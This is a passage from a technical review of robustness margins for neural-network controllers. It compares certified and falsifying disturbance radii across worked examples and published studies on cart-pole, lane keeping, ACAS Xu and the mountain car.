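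|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

Five points do worse than two because, with five, each value lasts an even number of steps and its pushes cancel. The signal's effect depends on whether it can match the loop's natural frequency, which a resonance attack on a cart-pole controller also exploits.

Random noise can produce that alternating pattern but almost never does. Suppose a tester draws each of the ten offsets uniformly between −ε and ε. At ε = 0.2, about one run in 200 ends outside the limits. At ε = 0.11, violations are still possible, but only about one run in five billion produces one, because all ten offsets must alternate in sign and nearly all must be close to full size. In 1,000 runs, the tester would very likely find a violation at 0.2, twice the true margin, and almost certainly none at 0.12.

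Learned controllers also perform worse under disturbances found by deliberate search than under random ones. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that even state-of-the-art walking controllers for four-legged robots can fail under carefully designed sequences of small disturbances. In the fixed-wing study, the learned controller's maximum path error averaged 6.50 m under random model errors and 8.02 m under adversarial ones, with 1,000 trials of each.

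Structured attacks can also miss failures. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) trained an adversary to crash a plant by jamming as few of the controller's transmissions as possible, so disturbance size is the number of jammed transmissions. The adversary crashed all four controllers on each of three plants in every episode. A greedy attack failed against a linear quadrotor controller in 42% of episodes, and periodic jamming failed against a linear pendulum controller in 97%.

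Random search is still worth using as a baseline. In the falsification category of the yearly competition, described in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), random search found no violation of the speed limit of 120 in ten trials of up to 1,500 simulations. That is unsurprising if constant full throttle exceeds the limit by only 0.21. But on a combined requirement for the same car, random search succeeded in every trial, after 59 simulations on average. The optimiser ATheNA needed 183, and ARIsTEO never succeeded.

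### Results on six simulated systems

Zhang and colleagues compared three searches on six systems with trained controllers. The one-layer search adds the deviation distance to the objective of an existing falsifier, Breach or PsyTaLiRo. Both two-layer searches use CMA-ES in each layer, and one also uses the heuristic. They ran each search three times, with 10,000 simulations per run. In the two-layer searches, each run tested 100 deviations with 100 simulations each. The table gives the smallest violating deviation, measured as the normalised Euclidean distance from the nominal parameters, with the number of violations from all three runs in brackets.

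| System | Uncertain parameters | One-layer | Two-layer | Two-layer with heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | cart mass, pole mass, pole length, force | 0.300 (90) | 0.285 (69) | 0.256 (79) |
| LunarLander | wind, turbulence, gravity | none found | 0.026 (74) | 0.020 (84) |
| CarCircle | force, speed factor, steering factor | 0.143 (11) | 0.102 (22) | 0.068 (57) |
| CarRun | speed factor, steering factor | 0.191 (25) | 0.161 (68) | 0.156 (109) |
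| Cruise control | car mass, lead car's lowest and highest acceleration | not possible | 0.110 (43) | 0.138 (110) |
| Water tank | inflow rate, outflow rate | 0.299 (300) | 0.296 (54) | 0.319 (45) |

The plain two-layer search found a smaller deviation than the one-layer search on all four systems where both found violations. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the one-layer search's mixed objective. A small deviation that barely violates the requirement can score worse than a large one that violates it badly, so the one-layer search moves away from the boundary. On the water tank, it found 300 violations to the two-layer search's 54, but its closest violation was slightly further from nominal.

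With the heuristic, the search found a smaller minimum deviation on four systems and a larger one on two. For cruise control the minimum was 25% larger than without the heuristic, even though the search found more than twice as many violations. For the water tank it was 8% larger and also exceeded the one-layer result. The published figures pool the three runs, so readers cannot tell from them how much of each difference is due to chance.

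These differences show how much a falsifying radius can depend on the search. On CarCircle, the one-layer search found a radius of 0.143, more than twice the 0.068 that the heuristic search found for the same controller with the same number of simulations. Each figure is a valid upper bound for its simulator, so the smallest is the one to report. The gap between 0.068 and the true margin is unknown. Researchers can measure that gap only when they also know the provably smallest noise that breaks the controller.

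On LunarLander, the one-layer search ran 30,000 simulations without finding a violation, but the two-layer searches found violations at 0.026 and 0.020, the smallest distances in the table. An unsuccessful search is therefore weak evidence of safety. Reports of such a search should give the number of simulations, the control points and the algorithm, and should not present the tested size as safe. Some tools add a statistical statement to their results. Part-X, a method in the competition, gives probabilistic guarantees about the presence of violations, assuming that robustness is locally continuous, but these are weaker than a proof for every disturbance.

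### Search methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mainly tries to find a violation with fewer simulations. In *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025) train a neural network or a decision tree to imitate the whole system, then search this surrogate because it takes less computation to run. With a neural surrogate, they can use attack algorithms developed for image classifiers. CRLFal, a new entrant in the 2026 competition, trains a reinforcement learning agent to choose the input step by step. The agent's reward depends on how much the behaviour so far contributes to a violation, so it gets feedback before the run ends. CRLFal found a violation of the speed limit in all ten trials, after 31 simulations on average, though its inputs were more restricted in form than those of the random search.

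Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use a large language model as the optimiser. Their prompt contains the requirement, the signal names, earlier inputs with their robustness values, and the outputs at the instant that determined ρ. On 14 of 21 competition requirements, the method needed fewer simulations on average than existing tools. On six, it typically succeeded at the first attempt, which a numerical optimiser could do only by luck. The model can infer a good deal about what to try from names such as "throttle" and "speed", and it may also have seen the benchmarks in training because they are public. A vector of unnamed sensor errors would help it less.

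Most of these methods look for any violation within a fixed input range, so measuring a falsifying radius requires an outer search that narrows the range. For example, the input to the competition's steam condenser, which is controlled by a recurrent neural network, may vary between 3.99 and 4.01. A user could treat the half-width of 0.01 as ε and lower it until the tools no longer find violations.

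### Replaying a counterexample

A falsifying radius is comparable to a certified radius only if the violation recurs when replayed on the model that the verifier used, with the same control period and the same rule for holding commands. The replay needs the exact initial state, parameter values and disturbance sequence, and a check that each lies within its allowed range. Zhang and colleagues ran their searches in simulators such as the physics engine PyBullet, so their distances could not be compared directly with a certificate for a simplified set of equations.

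Searches that work on an approximation most need to check their counterexamples on the original system. Kundu and colleagues run every counterexample from the surrogate on the original system. If one is spurious, they exclude it from the search space and continue. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (2026), a study of adaptive control, uses an adversary that delays choosing the plant parameter and picks any next state that some admissible choice could produce. Afterwards, the procedure reconstructs one fixed parameter and an explicit disturbance sequence, checks that every disturbance is within the bound, and replays the sequence to confirm that it produces the same trajectory.

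Numerical integration can create violations that the model does not have. Suppose a plant follows dx/dt = −25x, starts at 1 and must stay between −2 and 2. The true state decays to 0.007 within 0.2 s. A simulator that uses Euler's method with a step of 0.1 s multiplies the state by 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 at each step, so it computes 2.25 after two steps and reports a violation. A much smaller step removes this false violation. If ρ is only slightly negative, the user should repeat the run with tighter tolerances or enclose the trajectory with set computations, as CORA does. A simulator that records the state every 0.1 s can also miss a brief violation between samples.

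In the competition, the organisers' validator rejected some of ARIsTEO's counterexamples for a fuel controller because of rounding. The original throttle angles were just below 61.2 degrees, but the export to a text file rounded them up to exactly 61.2, which the rules exclude. Some results from FalCAuN also failed validation, because that tool evaluates the requirement only at discrete instants. A falsifying radius should be rounded up when reported, since writing 0.3004 as 0.300 would imply a violation at a radius where none has been found.

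### False alarms in lane keeping

A search can also test single steps instead of whole trajectories. It starts from a controlled invariant set, which is a set of states where some allowed command always keeps the system inside the set, whatever the disturbance. If the network's command can move the system out of this set, the search reports a counterexample. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018) used such a set to test conventional lane-keeping controllers. Initial states on the set's boundary exposed early failures, and specially generated road profiles exposed failures under persistent disturbances.

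The set can be too strict for a controller that has a preview of upcoming disturbances. In an invented example, a car's offset from the lane centre follows x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k) + d(k), where the command u(k) is between −1 and 1 and the push from the road d(k) is between −0.5 and 0.5. The offset must stay between −1 and 1. Without a preview, a controller can guarantee this only if the offset starts between −0.5 and 0.5. From 0.9, a push of 0.5 takes the car to at least 1.3. But if the preview shows that the next push will be −0.5, the controller can let the car drift to 0.9 and then bring it back to 0.3. A test that ignores the preview raises a false alarm as soon as the offset passes 0.5.

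A more recent lane-keeping study avoids many such alarms by treating the sensed reference path as a preview of the disturbance. Its neural network controllers do a job normally done by model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead. The method uses the preview to build a larger invariant set and turns safety into conditions on the network's inputs and outputs that a neural network verifier can check. It falsified three neural controllers within minutes and found counterexamples even where a network performed as well as the predictive controller under normal conditions.

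The car's state can leave an invariant set while the car is still in its lane. To get a falsifying radius from such a counterexample, the user has to continue the simulation with allowed disturbances until the car crosses the lane limit, then take the peak of the whole disturbance sequence as the radius.

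## Cases in which the true margin can be computed

For some loops, an engineer can calculate the true margin instead of bounding it from above and below. Linear loops are the simplest case, and a ReLU network behaves linearly as long as none of its units switches.

### A formula for linear loops

Suppose that the loop is x(k+1) = A x(k) + d(k), that every component of d(k) lies between −ε and ε, and that the state must satisfy h·x ≤ b at steps 1 to N. The row vector h holds one weight per state variable. For a limit on speed alone, it has a 1 in the place of the speed and zeros elsewhere. Substituting the equation into itself gives

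x(k) = A^k x(0) + d(k−1) + A d(k−2) + … + A^(k−1) d(0).

After multiplication by h, the disturbance d(k−1−i) has the weights h·A^i. The disturbances do not depend on one another, so the worst case makes every term as large as possible. Each component of the disturbance equals ε where its weight is positive and −ε where it is negative. The term then contributes ε times the 1-norm of h·A^i, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The largest possible value of h·x(k) is therefore

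h·A^k x(0) + ε (‖h‖₁ + ‖h·A‖₁ + … + ‖h·A^(k−1)‖₁).

This must not exceed b at any step, so

ε* = min over k = 1, …, N of (b − h·A^k x(0)) / (‖h‖₁ + ‖h·A‖₁ + … + ‖h·A^(k−1)‖₁),

provided that the undisturbed trajectory is safe. If there are several constraints, the smallest result is the margin. The signs of the weights also spell out a disturbance that takes the state exactly to its limit, so the proof and the counterexample meet at the same number.

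Some disturbances act directly on only part of the state. Wind, for example, directly changes a vehicle's speed but not its position. If a disturbance enters through a matrix E, h·A^i·E replaces h·A^i in the formula. Sensor noise ν on a linear controller u = K(x + ν) enters this way, with E = BK, where B is the matrix through which commands act on the plant. An unknown parameter that multiplies the state has no such formula, because its effect on x(k) is not linear.

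The three-step example from Saoud and colleagues illustrates the calculation. The rows of A are (0.1, −1) and (−0.5, −0.2), and both components must lie between −3.5 and 2.5 at step 3. Starting from (−4, 6), the undisturbed state at step 3 is (−3.184, 0.112), so the first component is 0.316 above its lower limit. The three norms for that component are 1, 1.1 and 0.61, which sum to 2.71. The margin is therefore 0.316/2.71 = 0.1166, which matches the published value. Starting from (−4, −4), the same calculation gives 0.384/2.71 = 0.1417. The published value for that corner, the 0.417 quoted earlier, is evidently missing a digit. The correction does not change the margin for the whole square.

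### Exact and approximate results of Saoud and colleagues

Saoud and colleagues compute the exact margin of a linear system with a linear program. Their condition must hold for every disturbance in a box, which means infinitely many inequalities. Farkas' lemma replaces these with a search for a non-negative matrix of multipliers that combines the inequalities defining the box into the required ones. The problem is linear in 1/ε. For a box, the best multipliers are the absolute values of the weights, which gives the formula above. The program also accepts other disturbance sets with flat faces, such as one that limits the sum of two gusts. The two theorems as printed have ε where the proofs have 1/ε, so an implementation should follow the proofs.

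The exact results cover two requirements: staying in a safe set for N steps, and being in a target set at exactly step N. Reaching the target at any time within N steps is harder, because different disturbances may lead to different arrival times. The best margin for a single arrival time is therefore only a lower bound. A one-step example in the paper shows how loose such a bound can be. The undisturbed state lands on the edge shared by two adjacent boxes. The margin for landing in either box alone is 0, because an arbitrarily small disturbance can move the state into the other box, but the margin for landing in their union is 0.5.

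For this kind of requirement, Saoud and colleagues also propose scenario optimisation, which checks a finite number of randomly drawn disturbance sequences. For a motor that must reach a target within three steps, it gives a margin of 0.0485 with 99% confidence. In their plot of 1,000 random runs with disturbances up to that size, some runs miss the target. Each miss is a counterexample, so 0.0485 is an upper bound on the true margin and not a certified radius.

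For nonlinear systems, the linear bounds and the bisection with dReal both give only lower bounds on the true margin. If dReal reports that no violation exists, this is proven, but a violation it reports may exist only in a version of the problem that the solver has relaxed by a small tolerance. Bisection therefore gives a certified radius that is usually close to the true margin. In the car-following example, the value of 0.0121 corresponds to an error of 0.012 m/s in the lead car's speed together with an error of 16.6 N in the force on the following car.

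The linear bounds rest on a lemma that uses limits on the slopes of f to place f(x) between a lower and an upper matrix times x, but this order reverses for negative states. If f(0) = 0 and the slope lies between 0.5 and 2, f(−1) lies between −2 and −0.5, whereas the lemma would make −0.5 the lower limit. Applying the bounds over several steps also requires matrices without negative entries, and the car-following example has an entry of −1. Its result of 0.0042 is still a safe size, because dReal proved safety up to 0.0121.

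### Continuous time

In continuous time, the sum in the formula becomes an integral. For dx/dt = Ax + d, the limit at time t is

(b − h·e^(At) x(0)) / ∫₀ᵗ ‖h·e^(As)‖₁ ds,

and the margin is the smallest such value up to the horizon. In their paper of April 2026, Das and colleagues treat a wider class of requirements, written in signal temporal logic, which can attach time intervals to each condition. One example asks that five rooms stay between 16 and 24 °C for six hours, and between 18 and 22 °C from the third hour to the fourth.

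The method encloses every disturbed trajectory in an envelope around the undisturbed one. To compute the envelope's width, it splits A into modes (the Jordan form), keeps only each mode's growth or decay rate, and takes absolute values. This ignores oscillation, so effects that would partly cancel add up instead, and the resulting margin is only a lower bound even for linear systems. In one of the paper's examples, the linear part has eigenvalues −0.5 ± 2i. According to the exact integral, disturbances of size ε can push each component by about 2.55ε in the long run. The envelope allows for 4ε, so a margin based on it is 36% too small.

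For a motor, Das and colleagues report a tolerable disturbance of 0.2089 with their envelope and only 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ with a cruder one that uses absolute values throughout. The choice of envelope therefore matters greatly, but neither number fits the requirement as printed, which forbids a negative current for 20 s. Without a disturbance the current decays almost to zero, so even a tiny constant disturbance in the negative direction violates the requirement. The printed limits probably contain an error.

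The step from the envelope to the requirement also has a weakness. Das and colleagues check trajectories obtained by scaling the envelope up and down, but a real trajectory can cross from one side of the envelope to the other. Suppose that dx/dt = −x + d, starting from 0, and that x must be at most 0.1 at time 1 or at least −0.1 at time 2. Every scaled trajectory meets this requirement at every disturbance size, because it stays on one side of zero. A disturbance that pushes first up and then down can violate both conditions once its size exceeds about 0.22. The method is safe for requirements that keep each component between fixed limits throughout, but requirements with "either/or" or "eventually" need a separate argument.

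For nonlinear systems, the method linearises the dynamics around a resting state and subtracts a bound on the linearisation error from the margin. The result holds only while the trajectories stay near that state. In a traffic example, an autonomous car must keep at least 3 m from a fire truck at a crossing. Applied to a linearised model, the method gives a margin of 2.09 m/s for speed disturbances. A simulation with a disturbance of 3 m/s ends in a collision.

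### ReLU networks that do not switch

Each unit of a ReLU network is either on, passing its input through, or off. *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis* (Karg and Lucia, 2020) shows that the states that share one pattern of on and off units form a region with flat faces. Within each region, the network computes u = Kx + c with a fixed matrix K and a fixed vector c. If the plant is also linear, the closed loop is linear there, apart from a constant.

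The margin formula then applies only if the disturbances cannot push the state across a face of the region. Each face is a linear constraint, so the same formula gives the disturbance size at which a unit could first switch. If the disturbance size that reaches the safety limit is smaller than this switching size, it is the true margin. Otherwise, the switching size is a certified radius, and the true margin may be larger. The undisturbed trajectory may pass through different regions at different steps, as long as the disturbances cannot change which region the state is in at any step. Products of different matrices then replace the powers of A.

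The invented plant from the first section has A = 2 while its controller outputs zero. With a limit of 0.9, the formula gives the known margin of 0.3 for two steps, because no disturbance of that size makes the controller switch. The margin is 0.9/7, or about 0.129, for three steps and 0.06 for four, and the controller does not switch in either case.

If the limit were 1.6, the formula would give 1.6/3, or about 0.53, for two steps. But a first push above 0.5 makes the controller respond, so the formula proves safety only up to 0.5. A first push of exactly 0.5 moves the state furthest, because the controller more than cancels the effect of anything beyond it. The state can then reach 1 + ε, which equals the limit when ε is 0.6, so the true margin is 0.6.

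### Encoding the switches

When units do switch, a solver can try both positions of each switch. The problem becomes a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables may take only the values 0 and 1. Suppose that a unit's input a always lies between L < 0 and U > 0. The unit's output z and its switch s then satisfy

z ≥ a, z ≤ a − L(1 − s), 0 ≤ z ≤ U s, s ∈ {0, 1}.

When s = 1, these constraints force z = a, and when s = 0, they force z = 0 and a ≤ 0. The encoding is exact and requires one copy of the network for each control step.

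Karg and Lucia use such a program to find the furthest state the loop can reach in a given direction. The same constraints can give the margin, because the condition −ε ≤ d(k) ≤ ε remains linear when ε is a variable. The solver minimises ε subject to the plant's equation, the network's constraints and h·x(k) ≥ b at a chosen step k. The smallest result over all steps and safety constraints is the true margin, found without bisection (if touching the limit counts as a violation). L and U must hold for every disturbance the program allows, so the user should first cap ε at a known falsifying radius. If the solver runs out of time, its best solution is a falsifying radius and its proven lower bound is a certified radius, apart from numerical tolerances.

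The difficulty is the number of switches. In *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, Sosnin and Tsay (2024) trained 100 controllers for a linear plant with four states. Each controller had six layers of ten neurons, so four steps require 240 switches. They asked how far the state could move in one random direction, starting anywhere in a large set and without disturbances. Each problem had a limit of one hour on a server with up to 32 threads. The table shows how the results depended on the method for computing L and U. Solve times are averages over the networks that every method solved.

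| Method for L and U | Time for the bounds | Solve time | Solved out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals, layer by layer | 0.03 s | 996 s | 76 |
| CROWN | 1.4 s | 933 s | 73 |
| Linear programs, tightest version | 85 s | 272 s | 96 |
| Exact bounds from mixed-integer programs | 1,126 s | 5.7 s | 100 |

Tight bounds help because they settle many switches in advance and let the solver discard more combinations. The exact bounds took 19 minutes on average to compute, but the user can reuse them for other directions. Networks with a single layer of 60 neurons had the same number of switches but were much easier. The solver finished all 100 with every method, in 76 s or less on average. Over four steps, the deep network amounts to 24 layers in a row, and loose bounds grow looser in each layer.

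These measurements suggest that exact answers are realistic for networks with dozens of neurons over a few steps. The competition's cruise-control network, with 100 neurons and 50 commands, would need 5,000 switches, and its plant is not linear. A longer horizon is sometimes manageable if the switching stops. Karg and Lucia showed that, with a controller of ten hidden neurons, every trajectory is after six steps in a region that it cannot leave and where the network acts as a fixed linear controller, so they needed no switches from then on. With disturbances, the proof would also have to show that none of them can push the state out of that region.

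Some tools can move gradually between exact and approximate analysis. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) covers networks with internal memory and describes reachable sets with hybrid zonotopes, which are zonotopes with additional on/off variables. The user limits the number of these variables. The method ranks the ReLU units by the area of the triangle that would replace each one, represents those with the largest areas exactly, and relaxes the rest. If the limit is high enough to represent every unit exactly, a failed safety test means that the loop is unsafe, and bisection on ε would then converge to the true margin.

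### A tree search for controllers with discrete actions

Some networks choose among a few fixed actions, such as "turn left" and "turn right". Sensor noise can then harm the control loop only by changing the chosen action. Each state therefore has only a few possible next states, even though the noise can take infinitely many values, and the possible trajectories form a tree with one branch per action at each state. A 2023 search method uses this tree to find the least noise that makes a controller fail from a given initial state. It measures noise as a percentage of each sensor's range and takes the largest value at any step as the noise of the trajectory.

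The method works as follows:

1. At the current state, consider each action in turn. Use a network verifier in a binary search to find the least noise that makes the network choose that action. The action that the network would choose anyway needs no noise.
2. Simulate each action for one step and add the resulting state to the tree. Label it with the larger of the noise just found and the noise already needed to reach the current state.
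3. Continue from the unexplored state with the smallest label.
4. Stop when that state is unsafe. Its label is the margin.

In an invented example, an aircraft collides if it flies straight twice in a row. Without noise, the network would turn at once, but noise of 0.3% makes it fly straight, and noise of 0.9% at the next step makes it do so again. The search first explores the state after the turn, then the state with label 0.3%, and then finds the collision at 0.9%. If turning first and then flying straight also led to a collision, but only with 1.5% noise, the search would never explore that branch.

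The returned noise level is minimal. If another unsafe trajectory needed less noise, all its states would have labels below the returned level, so the search would have explored them first and stopped at that trajectory's unsafe state. By the same argument, a search interrupted before it finds a failure still gives a guarantee. If the smallest unexplored label is 1.2%, the controller is safe under any noise below 1.2%, for trajectories up to the maximum length.

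The developers ran a binary search with nnenum, a verifier based on star sets, to a tolerance of 0.01% of each sensor's range. On the cart-pole task, with trajectories of at most 15 steps, the minimum noise they found was 1.6%. They compared this minimum with three published attacks in 50 trials, starting from initial states where the search had found it.

| Method | First success at | Success in every trial at |
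|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Trained adversary | 1.65% | 2.5% |
| Critical Point Attack | 13.2% | 18.5% |
| Strategic Attack | 14.7% | 23.9% |

The trained adversary, a second network that learns to lower the controller's reward, came within about 3% of the true margin. The other two attacks overestimated it by factors of eight and nine, but they are designed to disturb as few steps as possible. The Strategic Attack acts only when the controller strongly prefers one action, and the Critical Point Attack uses a planning model to choose a series of consecutive steps. Both typically disturbed about eight steps, though the tree search found failures with as few as six.

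The second main test was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The search ran backwards from a collision until it reached a safe state, so it needed no maximum length. Across the sampled collision states, the smallest noise that led to a collision was 0.63%. When only the measured direction to the other aircraft was noisy, a collision required noise of 1.38% of the range, or about 5 degrees. In most of the ACAS Xu trajectories, more than three quarters of the steps needed some noise, and no trajectory in any of the tests failed because of noise at a single step.

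Each search covers only one initial or final state. To cover a set, the developers used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to earlier results and uses it to choose the next state. This came close to the minimum after about 110 searches, while random sampling took more than 200. But it did not reliably find the 0.63% case and settled on one at 0.65%, because the noise threshold jumps between neighbouring states. For the whole set of collision states, 0.63% is an upper bound on the minimum, because an untested state may need less noise.

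The size of the tree also limits the method. Two actions over 15 steps give 32,768 possible trajectories, while 16 actions give about 10¹⁸. The search explores only trajectories with small labels, but there can still be too many of these. Forward searches therefore need a maximum length, so they might miss a longer trajectory that fails with less noise.

The method does not work for controllers with continuous commands, because noise can lead to infinitely many next states. The developers tried to work around this for a wingman aircraft, which has to hold its position near a lead aircraft, by training a version of its controller with 16 actions. They found collisions at noise levels of 7.1% and above. When they replayed the noisy observations on the original continuous controller, the aircraft came close to the collision distance but did not collide in any trial. The 7.1% is therefore a margin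 only for the 16-action controller, and is neither a certified nor a falsifying radius for the continuous one.

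## What the gap between certified and falsifying radius shows

Exact margins are available only for small or linear problems. For most neural controllers, an engineer has a certified radius c and a falsifying radius r and must judge what the distance between them means. If c is 0.1 and r is 0.4, the controller may tolerate almost 0.4 while the tool proves only a quarter of that. Or the controller may fail just above 0.1, under a disturbance that the search missed. The ratio of the two radii is a product of two factors:

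r / c = (r / ε*) × (ε* / c).

The factor r/ε* measures the weakness of the search, and ε*/c measures the conservatism of the verifier. Both are at least 1, so neither can exceed their product, r/c. If r/c is 4, a perfect verifier would certify a radius at most four times as large for this controller, and possibly no larger. A ratio of 1.05 is more informative because it puts both radii within 5% of the true margin.

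A second tool can narrow the range for either factor. If another verifier certifies a larger radius c′ on the same problem, the true margin is at least c′, so the first verifier is conservative by a factor of at least c′/c. Nobody has computed the margin in the following two examples, but the two car-following results of Saoud and colleagues show that their linear bounds are conservative by a factor of at least 2.9. The CarCircle results of Zhang and colleagues show that the one-layer search overstates the margin by a factor of at least 2.1.

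### A loop with a known margin

In an invented loop, the plant is x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) + w(k), starting at 0, and each disturbance w(k) is at most ε in magnitude. The state must stay between −1 and 1 for five steps. The controller is a network with two neurons,

u = −0.7 ReLU(x) + 0.7 ReLU(−x).

The second term is zero when x is positive, and the first is zero when x is negative. The remaining term is −0.7x in both cases, so the network is the linear controller u = −0.7x and the loop is x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w(k). The worst disturbance pushes in the same direction at every step and takes the state to (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625)ε = 1.9375ε after five steps. The true margin is 1/1.9375, or 0.516.

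A tool that uses plain intervals records only that x lies between −s and s. Each ReLU then outputs a value between 0 and s, so the command lies between −0.7s and 0.7s. Because the intervals ignore the link between state and command, each step changes the half-width from s to 1.2s + 0.7s + ε = 1.9s + ε. After five steps it is (1 + 1.9 + 3.61 + 6.859 + 13.032)ε = 26.40ε, and the certified radius is 1/26.40, about 0.038.

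A better tool encloses each ReLU in the strip between parallel lines described earlier. For x between −s and s, each strip has slope 1/2 in the neuron's input and height s/2, so the command is within 0.35s of −0.7x. The next state is then within 0.35s + ε of 0.5x, and the half-width grows from s to at most 0.85s + ε. After five steps the half-width is 3.709ε, which gives a certified radius of about 0.270. The tool still loses some of the radius because it bounds the two neurons separately, although their errors always cancel.

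Now suppose that the falsifying search tries only single pulses. A pulse of size p moves the state to p, and the state then halves at every step, so the search finds violations only when p exceeds 1.0. A search over constant pushes finds them just above 0.516. The table shows the four combinations.

| Verifier and search | r / c | Search factor | Verifier factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals, single pulse | 26.4 | 1.94 | 13.6 |
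| Plain intervals, constant push | 13.6 | 1.00 | 13.6 |
| Linear ReLU bounds, single pulse | 3.71 | 1.94 | 1.91 |
| Linear ReLU bounds, constant push | 1.91 | 1.00 | 1.91 |

An engineer who had only the linear bounds and the single pulse would see a ratio of 3.71 between the falsifying and certified radii. The engineer could easily attribute the whole gap to the verifier, although the search accounts for slightly more than half of it on a logarithmic scale. With all four results, the engineer could work out, without knowing the true margin, that the plain intervals understate it by a factor of at least 0.270/0.038, or about 7, and at most 13.6.

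### A certificate and an attack on the same cart-pole

Wang, Weng and Daniel measured both the certified and the falsifying radius for the network that balances a pole on a cart. Their binary search over invariant-set proofs, described earlier, gives a curve of certified measurement error against the limit on the pole's lean. Their attack gives points above this curve, where a sequence of measurement errors drives the linearised model past the limit.

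The network has three layers, with 16 neurons in each hidden layer. Many of the trained networks achieved a perfect reward over the training horizon but became unstable in longer simulations. Since the certificate has to hold for all time, the reward was changed to penalise deviations and large commands. Error and lean are both given in units of 0.014 degrees, the largest error that the baseline can certify, so "level 5" means an error of up to 0.07 degrees.

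The baseline is the robust-control condition mentioned earlier, which uses only the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit change in input. This condition requires signals to shrink as they travel around the loop, which they stop doing above level 1. For a lean limit of 50 units (0.7 degrees), the invariant-set proof certifies level 5.3.

Both proofs concern the same network and plant, so the baseline is conservative by a factor of at least 5.3 at this limit. A rigorous baseline would do worse, because Wang, Weng and Daniel estimated the Lipschitz constant by sampling, which can only understate it. They note that the baseline is therefore not strictly a certificate. They also prove that their own conditions hold whenever the baseline's conditions hold.

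To build the attack, they split the network into a linear part and a remainder. With only the linear part in the loop, they calculate how much an error at each time step would change the pole's angle after 2,500 steps, or 50 s. They then give every error the maximum size and the sign prescribed by the worst-case rule for linear loops. Because the loop oscillates, the errors alternate in sign in time with the oscillation and excite the loop's resonance.

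Below level 1, the certificate and the attack give the same radius, so both give the true margin. This is probably because the network is almost linear near the upright position, so the remainder is negligible and both calculations add up the same absolute weights. Above level 1, the curves separate. The certificate treats the remainder as an extra disturbance that always takes its worst-case value, which can make the certified radius too small. The attack ignores the remainder when choosing the signs, so it can miss smaller disturbances that break the controller. The two curves alone don't show how much each effect contributes to the gap.

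At level 5, the attack makes the pole lean by 31.4 units. If the lean grew in proportion to the error, it would reach the limit of 50 at about level 8, roughly 1.5 times the certified 5.3. This is a rough estimate, because the network is no longer linear for errors that large.

In a million steps with random errors at level 5, the lean had a standard deviation of 1.1 and a maximum of 5.2. The attack reaches six times that maximum with errors of the same size, so a tester who used only random errors might wrongly conclude that the pole practically never leans further than 5.2. With the same assumption of proportional growth, random errors would break the limit of 50 only at about level 48. The ratio would then appear to be about 9, and nearly all of the increase would come from the search.

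In another experiment, Wang, Weng and Daniel replaced the known plant with a model learned from short episodes of random control. They refitted the model to 100 resampled data sets and used the largest deviations as the plant's uncertainty. With data from 100 episodes, the certified curve came very close to the one for the known linearised plant. With fewer episodes the uncertainty is larger, and the controller has to tolerate every plant within it, so even a perfect verifier may certify less. If the attack then targets only the true plant, part of the gap comes from missing data rather than from the verifier or the attack.

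### The mountain car

*A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, by Julian and Kochenderfer, applies the comparison to a requirement to reach a goal. A car in a valley must get to the top of a hill, but its engine is weaker than gravity on the steepest part, so it has to rock back and forth to gain speed. At every step, its position p and speed v change according to

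p ← p + v, v ← v + 0.0015(u + δ) − 0.0025 cos(3p),

where the network chooses u from −1, 0 and 1, and the disturbance δ lies between −w and w.

The proof covers every initial state, while the simulations start from 10,000 random states. With random disturbances, the longest time to the goal was the same at every level of w. The proof succeeds up to w = 0.25, and the car still arrives for every w below 0.5 if the disturbance always opposes the engine. If the car fails to arrive at w = 0.5, as this result suggests, the falsifying radius is twice the certified radius.

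Nobody has shown that constant opposition is the worst disturbance. A push that sometimes helps and sometimes hinders might do more harm to a car that must rock to gain speed, in which case the true margin would be below 0.5. Failure to arrive is also harder to demonstrate than a collision, because the car might have arrived after the simulation stopped. In this loop, an exactly repeated state would prove that the car never arrives. The opposing disturbance depends only on the command and the command only on the state, so the car would repeat the same cycle forever.

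Julian and Kochenderfer attribute part of the gap to over-approximation and say that smaller cells could reduce it. Their method divides the states into 341,523 rectangular cells. For each cell, a network verifier lists the actions the network can choose there. The method then encloses all possible next states in a polygon and marks as reachable every cell the polygon touches. Since the car may start anywhere, the method starts with all cells marked, and the proof is complete when only cells at the goal remain marked.

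Most of the over-approximation must come from the cells rather than from bounding the network. In the published counts, the verifier ReluVal found 344,127 possible actions across all cells, only 2,604 more than the number of cells. More than 99% of the cells therefore have only one possible action, and in those cells bounding the network adds no error. The cells add error because, if a polygon touches the corner of a cell, the method assumes at the next step that the car could be anywhere in that cell.

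This matters most where the car moves slowly. If a cell overlaps its own set of next states, the method cannot rule out that the car stays there forever, so Julian and Kochenderfer divided such cells until the overlap disappeared. The grid became finest at low speeds, at the bottom of the valley and near p = 0.4, where the engine only just overcomes gravity. A disturbance creates new overlaps by enlarging the polygons, and it also moves the critical region. At full power, the engine balances gravity at p = 0.31 without a disturbance, at 0.37 with an opposing disturbance of 0.25, and at 0.42 with one of 0.5. A grid that is fine enough for the undisturbed car may therefore be too coarse higher up the hill with a disturbance.

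A finer grid would have been a quick test. Halving both sides of every cell gives about 1.37 million cells. ReluVal needed 73 s for the original grid on a single processor, so the finer grid would take about five minutes at the same speed per cell. If the certified disturbance then rose towards 0.5, the size of the original cells had kept it low.

Sampling the network instead of verifying it would be unsafe. With 100 random samples per cell, Julian and Kochenderfer missed one action in one cell, and a single missing action can invalidate the whole proof.

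### Recent paired measurements

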